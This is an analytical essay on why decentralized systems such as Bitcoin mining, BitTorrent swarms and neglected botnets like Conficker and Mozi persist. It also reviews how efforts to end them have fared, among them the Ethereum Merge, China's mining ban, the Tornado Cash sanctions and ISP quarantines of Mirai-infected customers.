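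Miners had good reason to look for other work. CoinShares estimated that publicly listed miners spent an average of $79,995 in cash to produce each bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says*. That is nearly twice what a bitcoin was worth in early December 2026. Investors also encouraged the move. In early 2026, shares in a group of mining companies gained 56% while bitcoin lost 17%.

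The revenue figures overstate how much mining has stopped. AI's share of a company's revenue can rise because the company has added a new business or because its bitcoins are worth less, even if it has switched off no mining machines. The contracts also cover work that will take years. Bitcoin's price was also falling, so it is hard to distinguish the machines that AI displaced from those that had become unprofitable. Still, companies founded to mine bitcoin now treat mining as one of several uses for their power supply, which fits the withdrawal test's description of participants who stay for the money.

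The network has done better than some of its largest participants. Its hash rate rose from about 868,000 petahashes per second in late July to back above a million by November. While some companies were putting their money into AI, others were switching on mining machines, perhaps in places where AI companies don't want to build.

### Sharing files without pay

BitTorrent encourages people to upload through a system called *tit-for-tat*. As Cohen describes it, each user's program normally uploads to four other users at a time and favours those who are sending it data fastest. It measures their speeds over about 20 seconds and updates its choices every ten seconds. It also tries one user regardless of speed, switching to another every 30 seconds. These trials help the program find better partners and help newcomers who have nothing to offer yet. A user who refuses to upload will usually download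 slowly.

This incentive disappears once the download is complete, because the program has nothing left to receive. It keeps uploading to the users it can reach fastest, but its owner gets nothing in return. Tit-for-tat is imperfect even during the download. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues found in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that users contribute capacity that does not directly improve their own downloads. Some of the system's success must therefore come from people leaving the standard settings alone or being generous.

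Many closed file-sharing communities record each member's *ratio*, the amount uploaded divided by the amount downloaded, and restrict or expel members whose ratio falls too low. Members therefore seed one file to keep the right to download others. Open networks have no such rule. Potgieter (2012), in *Availability of titles on peer-to-peer file sharing networks*, contrasts open networks with the home taping of the 1970s and 1980s, when people probably copied music mostly for friends who might return the favour. Strangers on the internet share a great deal without that social tie.

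Some seeders want to preserve recordings or books that might otherwise disappear, and others believe in principle that information should be free. Publishers of free software and scientific data use BitTorrent partly because downloaders bear much of the cost of distribution. Some people also keep seeding by default. An upload looks the same whatever the motive, so network measurements can't show how common each motive is. But the motives would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed. If a closed community shut down, members who had been seeding for their ratio would have no more reason to continue, while someone trying to save a rare film might consider seeding even more important.

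### How long shared files stay available

*Content Availability and Bundling in Swarming Systems* (Menasche, Rocha and colleagues, 2009) measured how often files had a seeder. From August 2008 to March 2009, the researchers ran monitoring programs on 300 computers. The programs joined the groups of users, or *swarms*, sharing newly listed files on Mininova, a large index site. They recorded which pieces of a file each user had but did not transfer the file. The researchers followed 45,693 swarms for at least a month each.

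Fewer than 35% of the swarms had a seeder online throughout their first month, when interest should have been highest. Over the whole study, almost 80% of the swarms had no seeder 80% of the time. Counting seeders somewhat overstates how often files were unavailable, because several people with incomplete copies can sometimes assemble the whole file between them. Still, the system generally outlived most of its contents. BitTorrent carried an estimated 30–50% of internet traffic at the time, although the typical file on it was usually unavailable.

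Popular files do much better. Potgieter followed an episode of *Desperate Housewives* in April 2010. Its seeders peaked at 11,187 the day after the swarm formed and fell to 4,416 within three days. The season's first episode, by then several months old, still had 334 seeders and 48 downloaders.

### A formula for availability

Menasche and colleagues used queueing theory, the mathematics of arrivals and departures, to explain how long a file remains available without a break. If seeders arrive at an average rate λ and each stays for an average time *s*, the average unbroken period is

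(e^(λ*s*) − 1) ÷ λ

where e is about 2.718. The product λ*s* is the average number of seeders online. It is the same quantity as *a* ÷ *r* in the earlier arithmetic of copies, because people who stay for an average of *s* days leave at a rate of 1 ÷ *s* a day. That earlier formula gives only an average, which is enough for a population of 10,000. With three seeders, chance matters a great deal, because all three may happen to be offline together.

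The formula follows from two facts about random arrivals. When seeders come and go independently, nobody is online for a share e^(−λ*s*) of the time. After the last seeder leaves, the next takes an average of 1 ÷ λ to arrive. The table assumes one arrival a day, so gaps last one day on average. If those gaps take up 5% of the time, the periods between them must last about 19 days on average.

| Average stay | Average unbroken availability | Share of time with no seeder |
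|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.7 days | 37% |
| 3 days | 19 days | 5% |
| 3.3 days | 26 days | 3.7% |
| 6 days | 402 days | 0.25% |
| 6.6 days | 734 days | 0.14% |

Doubling the stay from three days to six makes the average period of availability 21 times as long. A 10% increase lengthens that period by more than a third if seeders had been staying three days, and by 82% if they had been staying six. A change in habits that few seeders would notice can therefore decide whether a file survives. If seeders who used to stay six days began leaving after three, the average period of availability would fall from more than a year to less than three weeks.

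The formula assumes that seeders arrive at a constant rate, that they arrive and leave independently, and that a single seeder is enough to keep the file available. Seeders can stay for different lengths of time, because only the average matters. The formula also assumes that people who already have copies keep coming back at the same rate after a gap, although some of them will have deleted the file. Potgieter objects that arrivals are far from constant in the first days after publication, when much of the sharing happens. Over longer periods, interest usually fades, so the figure of 402 days applies only to the few files that attract steady interest for more than a year. Seeders can also leave together, for example when a popular index site closes, and then a large average number online protects the file from becoming unavailable much less than the formula suggests.

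BitTorrent has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment. When seeders leave, those who remain get no extra reward and may have to upload more. The closest equivalent is that Cohen designed the software to download the rarest pieces first, so that downloaders copy them before the people who have them leave. This helps only while somebody is still downloading. The last seeder may decide to stay longer, but only if they notice that they are the last and feel obliged to stay.

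People can also keep an unpopular file available by packaging it with others, so that someone who wants one episode of a series helps to preserve the whole season. Suppose two files each attract one seeder a day, who stays for a day. Each file is then available for an average of 1.7 days at a time. If a publisher combines them, and the package attracts two seeders a day who each stay for two days, it is available for an average of about 27 days at a time.

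Menasche and colleagues found this pattern on Mininova in May 2009. They found that 62% of book swarms had no seeder online, compared with 36% of swarms that offered collections of books. Publishers may simply take better care of collections, so packaging may not explain the whole difference. But 23 separate collections of *Garfield* comics had no seeder, while a larger collection containing all of them had seven.

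## Persistence through neglect

A shared file becomes unavailable when its last seeder loses interest, but a neglected copy of a worm keeps running until somebody bothers to remove it or the machine wears out.

### Why owners don't clean up

An infected home router can flood a stranger's website with traffic and knock it offline without the router's owner noticing, because the owner's own connection still works. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*. Anderson and Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't bear the full cost of its failure.

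Suppose cleaning a router takes $30 worth of its owner's time, and the infection costs the owner $5 a year and everyone else $100 a year. Cleaning it would be worthwhile for society, but the owner would spend $30 to save $5 a year. Even an owner attacked by the botnet would gain little, because removing one router from a botnet of 12,500 weakens its attacks by less than 0.01%.

Most owners never make this calculation, because they don't know about the infection. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a study of botnets that infect household devices, points out that people often can't tell their router is infected unless their internet connection suffers. Manufacturers also market routers as "plug and play", which encourages buyers to assume that a working connection is a secure one. According to DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*, computers at more than 700,000 internet addresses were still trying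 to reach Conficker's command servers around 2015, and most of the owners didn't know.

Owners who do find out still have to fix the device. Trend Micro says updating a router usually means finding the manufacturer's website, downloading the right version of the *firmware* (the device's built-in software), checking that it is genuine and uploading it to the router. Many people have not logged in to their router since they set it up, and others can't log in because it belongs to their internet provider. Conficker made repairs harder on Windows computers by turning off automatic updates and antivirus programs and by blocking security companies' websites.

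Some devices have no update to install. The owner of a cheap camera usually can't repair one faulty component of its firmware, so they depend on the manufacturer, which has already been paid and may have stopped supporting the model. Boa, a small web server built into many such devices, was discontinued in 2005, but Censys still found more than 500,000 machines running it in July 2026, including over 82,000 cameras. Boa often comes with the software that chip makers supply with their chips, so a camera's manufacturer may not know it is there. Most of these machines may be uninfected, but they give botnets a large supply of possible hosts.

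Internet providers could do more about infections than most computer owners, since they can see suspicious traffic and know whose connection it comes from. In *Economics of Malware* (2008), a study for the OECD, Van Eeten and Bauer found that providers bear some of the cost of their customers' infections, for example through support calls and complaints from other networks. This gives providers a reason to help, but a weak one when an infection causes little trouble. Jisc, which runs the network used by British universities, stopped its own monitoring for Conficker in February 2014 (Jisc, 2014). The monitoring produced only a handful of alerts a day, and Jisc decided the threat was too minor to justify the effort, though it continued to pass on reports from others.

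Sinkholes prevent most of a botnet's harm by cutting it off from its operator, but this can also remove much of the reason for anyone to clean the infected machines.

### Conficker, a decaying remnant

A *decaying remnant* is a neglected population that gains few new copies and shrinks slowly. The Conficker worm is an unusually well documented example because its copies contacted the defenders' sinkholes nearly every day for years. Asghari and colleagues analysed records of these contacts from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. Microsoft had released a patch for the main security flaw before the worm appeared, and the attackers lost control of most copies early, so later changes in the number of copies mainly reflected how quickly people cleaned or replaced their computers.

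The sinkholes recorded internet addresses, and the number of addresses could differ from the number of infected computers. German providers typically gave each customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. Over a week, one infected German computer could be counted as seven. The researchers reduced this problem by using the average number of addresses seen per hour. This missed computers that were switched off, but they could still compare rates of decline. They then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

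The curves had a similar shape almost everywhere. Infections rose quickly, levelled off and then declined. Asghari and colleagues described this with one formula for the time before the peak and another for the time after it:

before the peak: infections = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*(*t* − *t*₀)))

after the peak: infections = *H* × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

The first formula describes logistic growth, in which a population grows rapidly while it is small and slows as it approaches a limit. Here *K* is the limit, *g* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when infections reach half the limit. The second formula describes exponential decay, in which the population loses the same percentage every week. *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *t*ₚ is the date of the peak and *γ* is the weekly rate of decay. In every country, the formulas explained at least 95% of the variation over time.

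Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because Conficker had run out of vulnerable computers. The peak ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. The rate of decline, *γ*, varied much less, with a median of 0.009 a week. The infected population halves in ln 2 ÷ *γ* weeks and falls by 99% in ln 100 ÷ *γ* weeks. The table gives these times for the median country and for countries near the slow and fast ends of the range.

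| Country | Weekly decay rate | Fall in a year | Time to halve | Time to fall by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.005 | 23% | 2.7 years | 17.7 years |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 1.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Fast | 0.0133 | 50% | 1 year | 6.6 years |

A country whose infections peaked at the end of 2010 and declined at the median rate would still have had 1% of that peak in late 2020. But the decline may have slowed after the study ended. Nearly one million infections remained in 2014. By mid-2019, about 110,000 would have been left at the median rate and about 290,000 at the slow rate, but a press estimate that year was 500,000.

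That comparison is rough, because people have counted Conficker differently. Published figures for 2015 alone range from about 400,000 infected computers to DomainTools' 700,000 addresses. A slowdown would make sense, though, because the most attentive owners remove the worm first. In 2017 Trend Micro found that Conficker remained common on old versions of Windows that nobody updated regularly. Countries where infections decline slowly also account for a growing share of the remaining copies, which slows the worldwide decline even if no country's own rate changes.

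### Did national clean-up centres help?

Several countries set up anti-botnet centres to overcome the incentive problem. Germany's opened in 2010 with some government funding. It identified customers with infected computers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes.

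Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in countries with a centre than in countries without one. The *p*-value for the difference in decay rates was 0.54, meaning that if the centres had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large 54% of the time.

The comparison covered so few centres that it could have missed a modest benefit. The German centre's staff also said that much of the country's response to Conficker happened before the centre opened. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the sinkhole data to internet providers, but some providers may not have passed the warnings on, because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the study is weak evidence about what warnings achieve, but stronger evidence that setting up a centre doesn't guarantee that owners receive them.

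The Dutch figures are weak evidence that internet providers can speed up clean-up. Consumer providers' networks held 72% of the country's Conficker infections in 2010 and 37% in 2013, so home computers were being cleaned up faster than those in businesses and other organisations. In Germany the share fell only from 89% to 82%. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own clean-up programmes, although the study didn't test whether these caused the change.

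Two North American providers told the researchers that they had warned their customers about Conficker. Some customers ignored repeated warnings, and others cleaned their computers but were soon reinfected. Licensing rules prevented the providers from distributing some removal tools, so they had to send customers to various websites. Both providers nevertheless had relatively low peak infection levels.

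National conditions explained much more than the centres did. Together, a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of the vulnerable Windows versions. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections as countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, so they also miss automatic clean-ups.

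In many countries, the Conficker worm declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the versions it mostly infected. If infected computers had been replaced as often as others running those versions, upgrades alone would have reduced the worm faster. The computers that stayed infected seem to have belonged disproportionately to people who rarely changed anything, and some may have been forgotten machines that nobody used directly.

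### The harm that remnants can still do

Jisc's decision to stop looking for Conficker was reasonable if the worm was the only concern. But a computer that has had one infection for years is probably vulnerable to others. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker records with those of GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet that criminals used to steal banking details. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, about 1.9 million addresses contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole, and 284,000 of them, or 15%, also appeared in Conficker's records.

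Some of this overlap is only apparent, because two infected computers may share an address, or one may receive an address that another used earlier. When the researchers compared the lists day by day, the overlap fell to 6%. That is still far more than expected by chance, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband customers.

VPNFilter, which infected routers and storage devices, left a similar remnant. The FBI and its partners took over one of its control addresses in May 2018. More than 14,000 networks contacted the sinkhole in the first two months, and Trend Micro reports that 5,447 did so on a single day more than two years later. The counts cover different lengths of time, but at face value they imply a fall of about a third a year, close to Conficker's median rate. According to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026), the organisation had sent daily reports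 of VPNFilter infections to national security teams and network owners since the takeover.

Trend Micro also tested whether someone else could take control of the remaining devices. It had Shadowserver send them the signal VPNFilter was waiting for, and 363 networks connected back to the sinkhole. A criminal who understood the malware could have used those networks. Rival criminals may also have caused some of the decline in VPNFilter infections, because botnet operators often remove competing malware from the devices they take over, which leaves the owners no safer.

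Old infections can become useful to criminals again. In 2019, police seized the infrastructure of Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB drives. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reports that the worm was distributing CoffeeLoader, another malicious program, in November 2026.

### Mozi, a self-renewing infection

A *self-renewing infection* is a neglected population that replaces lost copies by infecting hosts again, with no one directing it. Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that emerged in September 2019, appears to be one. Each infected device can supply the complete program to the next, so Mozi doesn't need a central server to spread.

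In late 2023 somebody sent the Mozi botnet a *kill switch*, an update that replaced Mozi with a program that stopped the infection and went silent. Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities may have sent it. Many people thought this was the end of Mozi.

In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for surviving Mozi infections in 2025. To detect devices trying to spread Mozi, they set up about 2,000 internet addresses that answered connection attempts and recorded what the caller sent next. They also asked known Mozi devices for their lists of other infected devices every five minutes for about four months. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Studies from before the kill switch had reported daily averages of about 17,000 and between 10,000 and 20,000. The methods differ too much to show whether Mozi had shrunk by a quarter or fully recovered, but its numbers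 were roughly stable during the 2025 study.

Individual infections were usually short. Half lasted less than 10.4 hours, but the mean was 48.8 hours because a small number lasted for weeks or months. Each infection gets its own identification number, so the researchers could follow it even if the device's address changed. Some infections may end just because a device goes offline, without any decision by its owner.

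A stable population with such short lifetimes must be replacing its copies quickly. Dividing 12,501 hosts by the mean lifetime of 2.03 days gives about 6,100 new infections a day. This is probably too high, because the division should use the number of copies running at one moment, and the researchers counted every host they saw during the day. If *a* infections start each day and last an average of *s* days, a day's count includes the *a* × *s* copies already running at midnight and the *a* that start later. So

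*a* = 12,501 ÷ (*s* + 1)

which gives about 4,100 new infections a day. The lists collected from Mozi devices suggest an even lower figure. They contained about 350,000 different infections over roughly four months, or about 3,000 a day. The estimates may disagree because the 2,000 addresses caught only some of each device's activity. They could have missed the beginning and end of many infections, making lifetimes look too short and replacement too fast.

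Some new Mozi infections are repeat infections of the same device, because a camera that loses Mozi and catches it again the same evening gets a new identification number. Still, with 3,000 to 4,100 infections a day, new copies replace between about a third and a half of the running ones daily. Mozi has lasted because of this fast replacement. Conficker has lasted because removal is slow, and it took about ten months to lose a third of its copies in the median country.

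### Is anyone running Mozi?

Mohammed and colleagues found no sign that anyone was in charge of the Mozi malware. They collected hundreds of copies and identified five versions, all still circulating, and five sets of instructions passing between devices. No new version or set of instructions appeared during the study, and the newest security flaw that Mozi used dated from 2022. The two most common sets of instructions still directed devices to report to a website that appeared to be offline.

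Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets* describes a 2025 botnet that combines Mozi's peer-to-peer design with another botnet, AndroxGh0st, so someone was still using Mozi's design. But if that operator had been directing the population that Mohammed and colleagues measured, the researchers should have seen some new code or instructions in it. The old devices still follow their original instructions, so Mozi's makers could perhaps regain control if they returned.

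The study compared Mozi with a botnet that somebody was actively operating. That botnet used seven servers to supply its malicious program. Over the course of the study, 165,989 devices supplied Mozi's program, most of them household equipment whose owners probably didn't know their devices were involved.

A small number of long-lived devices keep Mozi's network connected. Each device keeps a list of up to 128 others and retains those that continue to answer, so devices that stay online for a long time gradually appear on more lists. One study identified 710 of these *supernodes*, and nearly 97% of all Mozi devices had listed at least one of them. The 83 devices that were active throughout the study made up 0.02% of the network, but 71% of the others had listed them.

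Mohammed and colleagues suggest that defenders could disrupt the Mozi botnet by removing its supernodes. This might well prevent anyone from sending it new orders, but it is less clear that it would stop Mozi from spreading, because infected devices search the internet on their own for other devices to infect and already carry the program needed to do so.

A population of infected machines can also grow without anyone improving the software. In September 2025 the number of addresses infected with Mozi in Pakistan rose sharply, and most of the increase came from one internet provider, where the count went from 4 to 1,014. Mozi had no new methods of attack, and the researchers ruled out changes in how providers assigned addresses. They think somebody had connected a batch of old or unsupported devices with flaws that Mozi could already exploit.

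### The epidemic threshold

Kephart and White, two researchers at IBM, adapted the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). In the simplest version, any infected device can reach any vulnerable one, and a device that loses the infection can catch it again. If *i* is the share of vulnerable devices that are infected, then

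daily change in *i* = *b* × *i* × (1 − *i*) − *r* × *i*

Here *r* is the removal rate, and *b* is the number of new infections each copy would cause in a day if every other vulnerable device were clean. The factor (1 − *i*) appears because trying to infect an already infected device has no effect.

Whether the infection persists depends on *b* ÷ *r*, the number of new infections that one copy would cause over its lifetime if all other devices were clean. Epidemiologists call this the *basic reproduction number*, or R₀. If R₀ is below one, the *epidemic threshold*, each generation of copies is smaller than the last and the infection dies out. If it is above one, the infection grows until so many devices already have it that each copy causes just one new infection before it disappears. The infected share then settles at 1 − 1 ÷ R₀.

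The table gives this model's predictions for a one-off sweep that deletes 90% of the copies and for a permanent doubling of the removal rate.

| R₀ | Long-run infected share | Long-run share after a 90% sweep | Long-run share after removal doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% |

A sweep has no lasting effect when R₀ is above the threshold, because it changes neither *b* nor *r*. This may be why Mozi survived its kill switch. If a few thousand infected devices missed the update, they could have rebuilt the population as long as enough other devices were still vulnerable. Doubling the removal rate halves R₀, which ends a weak infection but only reduces a strong one.

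Even above the threshold, a very small population could die out by bad luck if every copy happened to disappear before causing a new infection. The expected wait for this, measured in average lifetimes of a copy, is approximately

(R₀ ÷ (R₀ − 1)²) × √(2π ÷ *M*) × e^(*M* × (ln R₀ − 1 + 1 ÷ R₀))

where *M* is the number of vulnerable devices. Because *M* is in the exponent, the wait grows extremely quickly. Suppose that copies last two days on average and R₀ is 1.5. With 100 vulnerable devices, the infection would last about 11 years on average. With 200, it would last more than 10,000 years. Mozi has thousands of hosts at once, so chance alone won't end it. It will last until removal speeds up or vulnerable devices become scarcer.

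The threshold also depends on how machines are connected. Some worms spread only along existing links, such as the contacts in an email address book. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001) that a few very well-connected machines can make such an infection much harder to eliminate. In their model, an infection persists if the rate at which it crosses each link, divided by the removal rate, is greater than

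average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

If every machine has 10 links, this threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If instead 99% of machines have 5 links and 1% have 500, the average is still about 10, but the average of the squares is about 2,525, so the threshold falls to about 0.004. An infection 25 times weaker could then survive, because the machines with 500 links keep catching it and passing it on. In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

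This result probably has little bearing on how Mozi spreads. Its supernodes are well connected because many devices list them, but Mozi finds victims by scanning internet addresses, not by following those lists. The simpler model, in which any device can reach any other, is closer to how it spreads.

### From one kind to the other

Conficker was once a self-renewing infection too. It grew for about two years, even though a patch was available, because so many computers hadn't been patched. Then people replaced old computers or installed updates, so each remaining copy had fewer machines to infect. Eventually the average copy caused fewer than one new infection before it disappeared, and the population began to shrink. Mozi could decline the same way if people stopped connecting vulnerable devices, but the surge in Pakistan shows they haven't stopped.

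Asghari and colleagues considered and rejected epidemic models for Conficker. The basic models assume that infection and removal rates stay constant, which may be reasonable over a few weeks but not over six years. One standard model, which assumes that cleaned machines can't be reinfected, fitted the data fairly well, but the researchers knew that reinfection had been a serious problem in some companies. For some countries, very different combinations of infection and removal rates also fitted the same curve equally well. That made the models unsuitable for comparing how quickly countries were cleaning up, which the researchers needed to do.

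Their simpler model avoids this problem by measuring only the net decline, so it can't be used to tell how fast owners were cleaning individual computers. The count would fall by 0.9% a week if 0.9% of copies disappeared and nothing replaced them, or if 5% disappeared and new infections replaced 82% of those losses. In the second case, protecting all the clean computers against infection would cut the time for the population to halve from 77 weeks to about 14, even if nobody cleaned the infected ones any faster.

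## What has worked against each kind

People can try to end a system that has no off-switch by taking away the reward for running it, making it legally risky to run, telling the owners of the machines about it, or deleting the copies. Developers and governments have mostly removed rewards and created legal risk to stop willing participants, while internet providers and police have mostly fought infections by warning owners and deleting copies.

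### Ending the reward for mining Ethereum

Until September 2022, Ethereum paid miners much as Bitcoin does. Most of them used graphics cards, which can also mine several other currencies. On 15 September, in a long-planned change called the Merge, validators took over the miners' work and the network stopped accepting mined blocks. From then on, mining Ethereum earned nothing, however cheap the electricity was.

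The owners could switch their machines off or mine something else. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor estimated that about 25% of the computing power was moving to other currencies (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) measured the rise in computing power across the leading mined currencies. At its peak, the rise equaled at least 41% of Ethereum's former computing power, but only 12% remained more than five months later. The other machines had stopped mining or were doing work that the study didn't track.

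The other currencies couldn't support many newcomers because, as with Bitcoin, every extra machine reduces the others' share of the reward. Kiffer and colleagues found that profitability dropped by almost 90%. Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum, was the most obvious alternative. Vera estimated that even its best miners were spending $1.30 to $1.40 for every dollar they earned. Its computing power peaked on the day of the Merge and then fell by 47.6%, according to The Defiant, a news site.

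A month after the Merge, 23.29% of the former Ethereum miners were still mining, according to DSHR's Blog (2022). That share had fallen by 1.59 percentage points in a week, as owners switched off the equivalent of about 232,000 graphics cards. At that pace, only about 7% would have been left after five months, but Kiffer and colleagues measured 12%. The two estimates come from different methods, but the gap would make sense if owners with expensive power left first and those with cheap or free power stayed.

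A group of miners also kept a mined version of Ethereum running under the name EthereumPoW. Most users and businesses stayed with the main network, so the coins these miners earned were worth little. The miners could not stop the Merge because the value of their reward had always depended on other people wanting the coins.

Ethereum's developers had prepared the Merge for years and its users accepted it. No outside authority imposed it. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022) discusses whether other currencies, including Bitcoin, could make the same change. Bitcoin's users would have to agree to it, and a government that wanted to end Bitcoin mining couldn't make that decision for them. The Merge also ended only one way of running Ethereum, and the network carried on with a different set of willing participants.

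### China's ban on mining

China instead made mining legally risky. Nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining was there in May 2021, when the State Council called for a crackdown. Over the following weeks, provincial authorities ordered mining sites to close. Bitcoin still paid the same reward, but miners in China who kept mining could now lose their machines and power supply.

The network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. On 3 July the software cut the difficulty by about 28%, the largest cut up to then, which raised the pay for a given amount of work by about 39%. The ban therefore gave everyone outside China a better reason to mine. Owners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and miners already in those countries expanded. By the end of the year the network had regained its computing power.

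The ban on mining may not explain the whole fall. *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining's climate damages* attributes that summer's decline in Bitcoin's price and energy use partly to a separate Chinese measure, which barred banks and payment companies from handling cryptocurrency. A lower price could have driven out some miners in any country, so it wouldn't explain why so much of the decline was in China.

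Some miners stayed in China and kept mining. The University of Cambridge estimates mining locations from the internet addresses of miners who connect to large mining pools. It put China's share of world mining at zero in July and August 2021, then at about a fifth in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The researchers thought it more likely that miners had been hiding their location behind foreign proxies and had become less careful.

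Cutting the country's share of Bitcoin mining from nearly half to about a fifth was a partial success for a government that wanted to free up electricity. If the government had been trying to end Bitcoin, it would have failed within months, because miners could move their machines to a country where they could legally earn the same reward.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

The United States used legal risk against Tornado Cash, a program that nobody could delete. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. If a thousand people have each made one deposit, an observer who sees a withdrawal has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made it.

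On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. In 2020 its developers had given up the ability to change its contracts, so the Treasury couldn't order them to switch it off. The sanctions could work only by changing what users and the people running Ethereum were willing to do.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three-quarters.

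Some of these users may have left because Tornado Cash became harder to use, rather than out of fear of the law. Its main websites went offline, and some currency exchanges blocked its addresses. On the other hand, the sanctions applied mostly to Americans, so even perfect obedience wouldn't have brought the number of transactions to zero.

The pools recovered better than the traffic did. Users withdrew a lot of money right after the announcement, but the pools then slowly refilled. In the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether, average balances were higher after the sanctions than before. Part of that increase is misleading, because the earlier average includes the period when Tornado Cash was new and its pools were nearly empty. The 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, had a lower average balance than before. People could still hide small sums about as well as before, but anyone laundering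 millions had fewer deposits to hide them among.

The sanctions also put pressure on the people who add transactions to Ethereum's record. Specialised companies called *builders* usually choose the transactions for a block, and the validator whose turn it is picks one of the builders' blocks. In the year after the announcement, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose, so builders as a group weren't refusing them. Meanwhile, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury, arguing that it had no authority to sanction a program.

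A court ruled in the Treasury's favour on 17 August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. From then until the data end in December, one company, Titan Builder, included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still accepted. It had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that legal clarity mattered a great deal to builders. The timing supports this, since most of the large builders had kept including the transactions through a year of disputed sanctions and stopped within weeks of the judgment.

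This did little to stop the transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If one block in ten accepts Tornado Cash transactions, a user waits about two minutes on average. If 99% of blocks refused them, the average wait would be 20 minutes. The researchers see the dependence on Titan as a weakness in Ethereum's resistance to censorship, and losing Titan would have caused longer delays. But to shut Tornado Cash out completely, an authority would need nearly every builder and validator in the world to cooperate.

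Money doesn't seem to explain why some validators kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions despite the sanctions. Blocks containing these transactions paid validators up to 23% less in priority fees than other blocks did, and Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. The fees do suggest that users weren't paying large bounties to get their transactions accepted. They are weaker evidence of conviction, because any extra transaction brings in some fee, and a validator who had never thought about the sanctions would have behaved the same way as one who opposed them. The two largest validators, which proposed 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Some others never accepted any, and the researchers saw no validator change its policy.

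In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The legal risk lasted only as long as the legal authority behind it. The contracts had kept running throughout, so users could return without anyone restarting them.

### Warning owners and cutting off their internet

Owners who don't know about an infection can't respond to a court ruling about it. Mirai, a family of malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices, gave researchers a chance to test which ways of reaching such owners work. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but Mirai can infect it again if its weak password hasn't changed.

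Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form. The second group received the same advice by email and kept their normal connection. The third group heard nothing for two weeks.

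The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection had gone within 14 days and didn't reappear in the next 21.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no notice. Email made no measurable difference, but the groups were small. The three-percentage-point gap between email and no notice has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so a modest benefit from email is still possible.

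Most devices in the group that received no notice also became clean. About 37% of the infections there disappeared within an hour, perhaps because people switch some devices off when they aren't using them. But restarting a device doesn't protect it from reinfection, and vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. Yet only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier showed another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues didn't find a satisfactory explanation for this. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computer, which has no effect on a camera.

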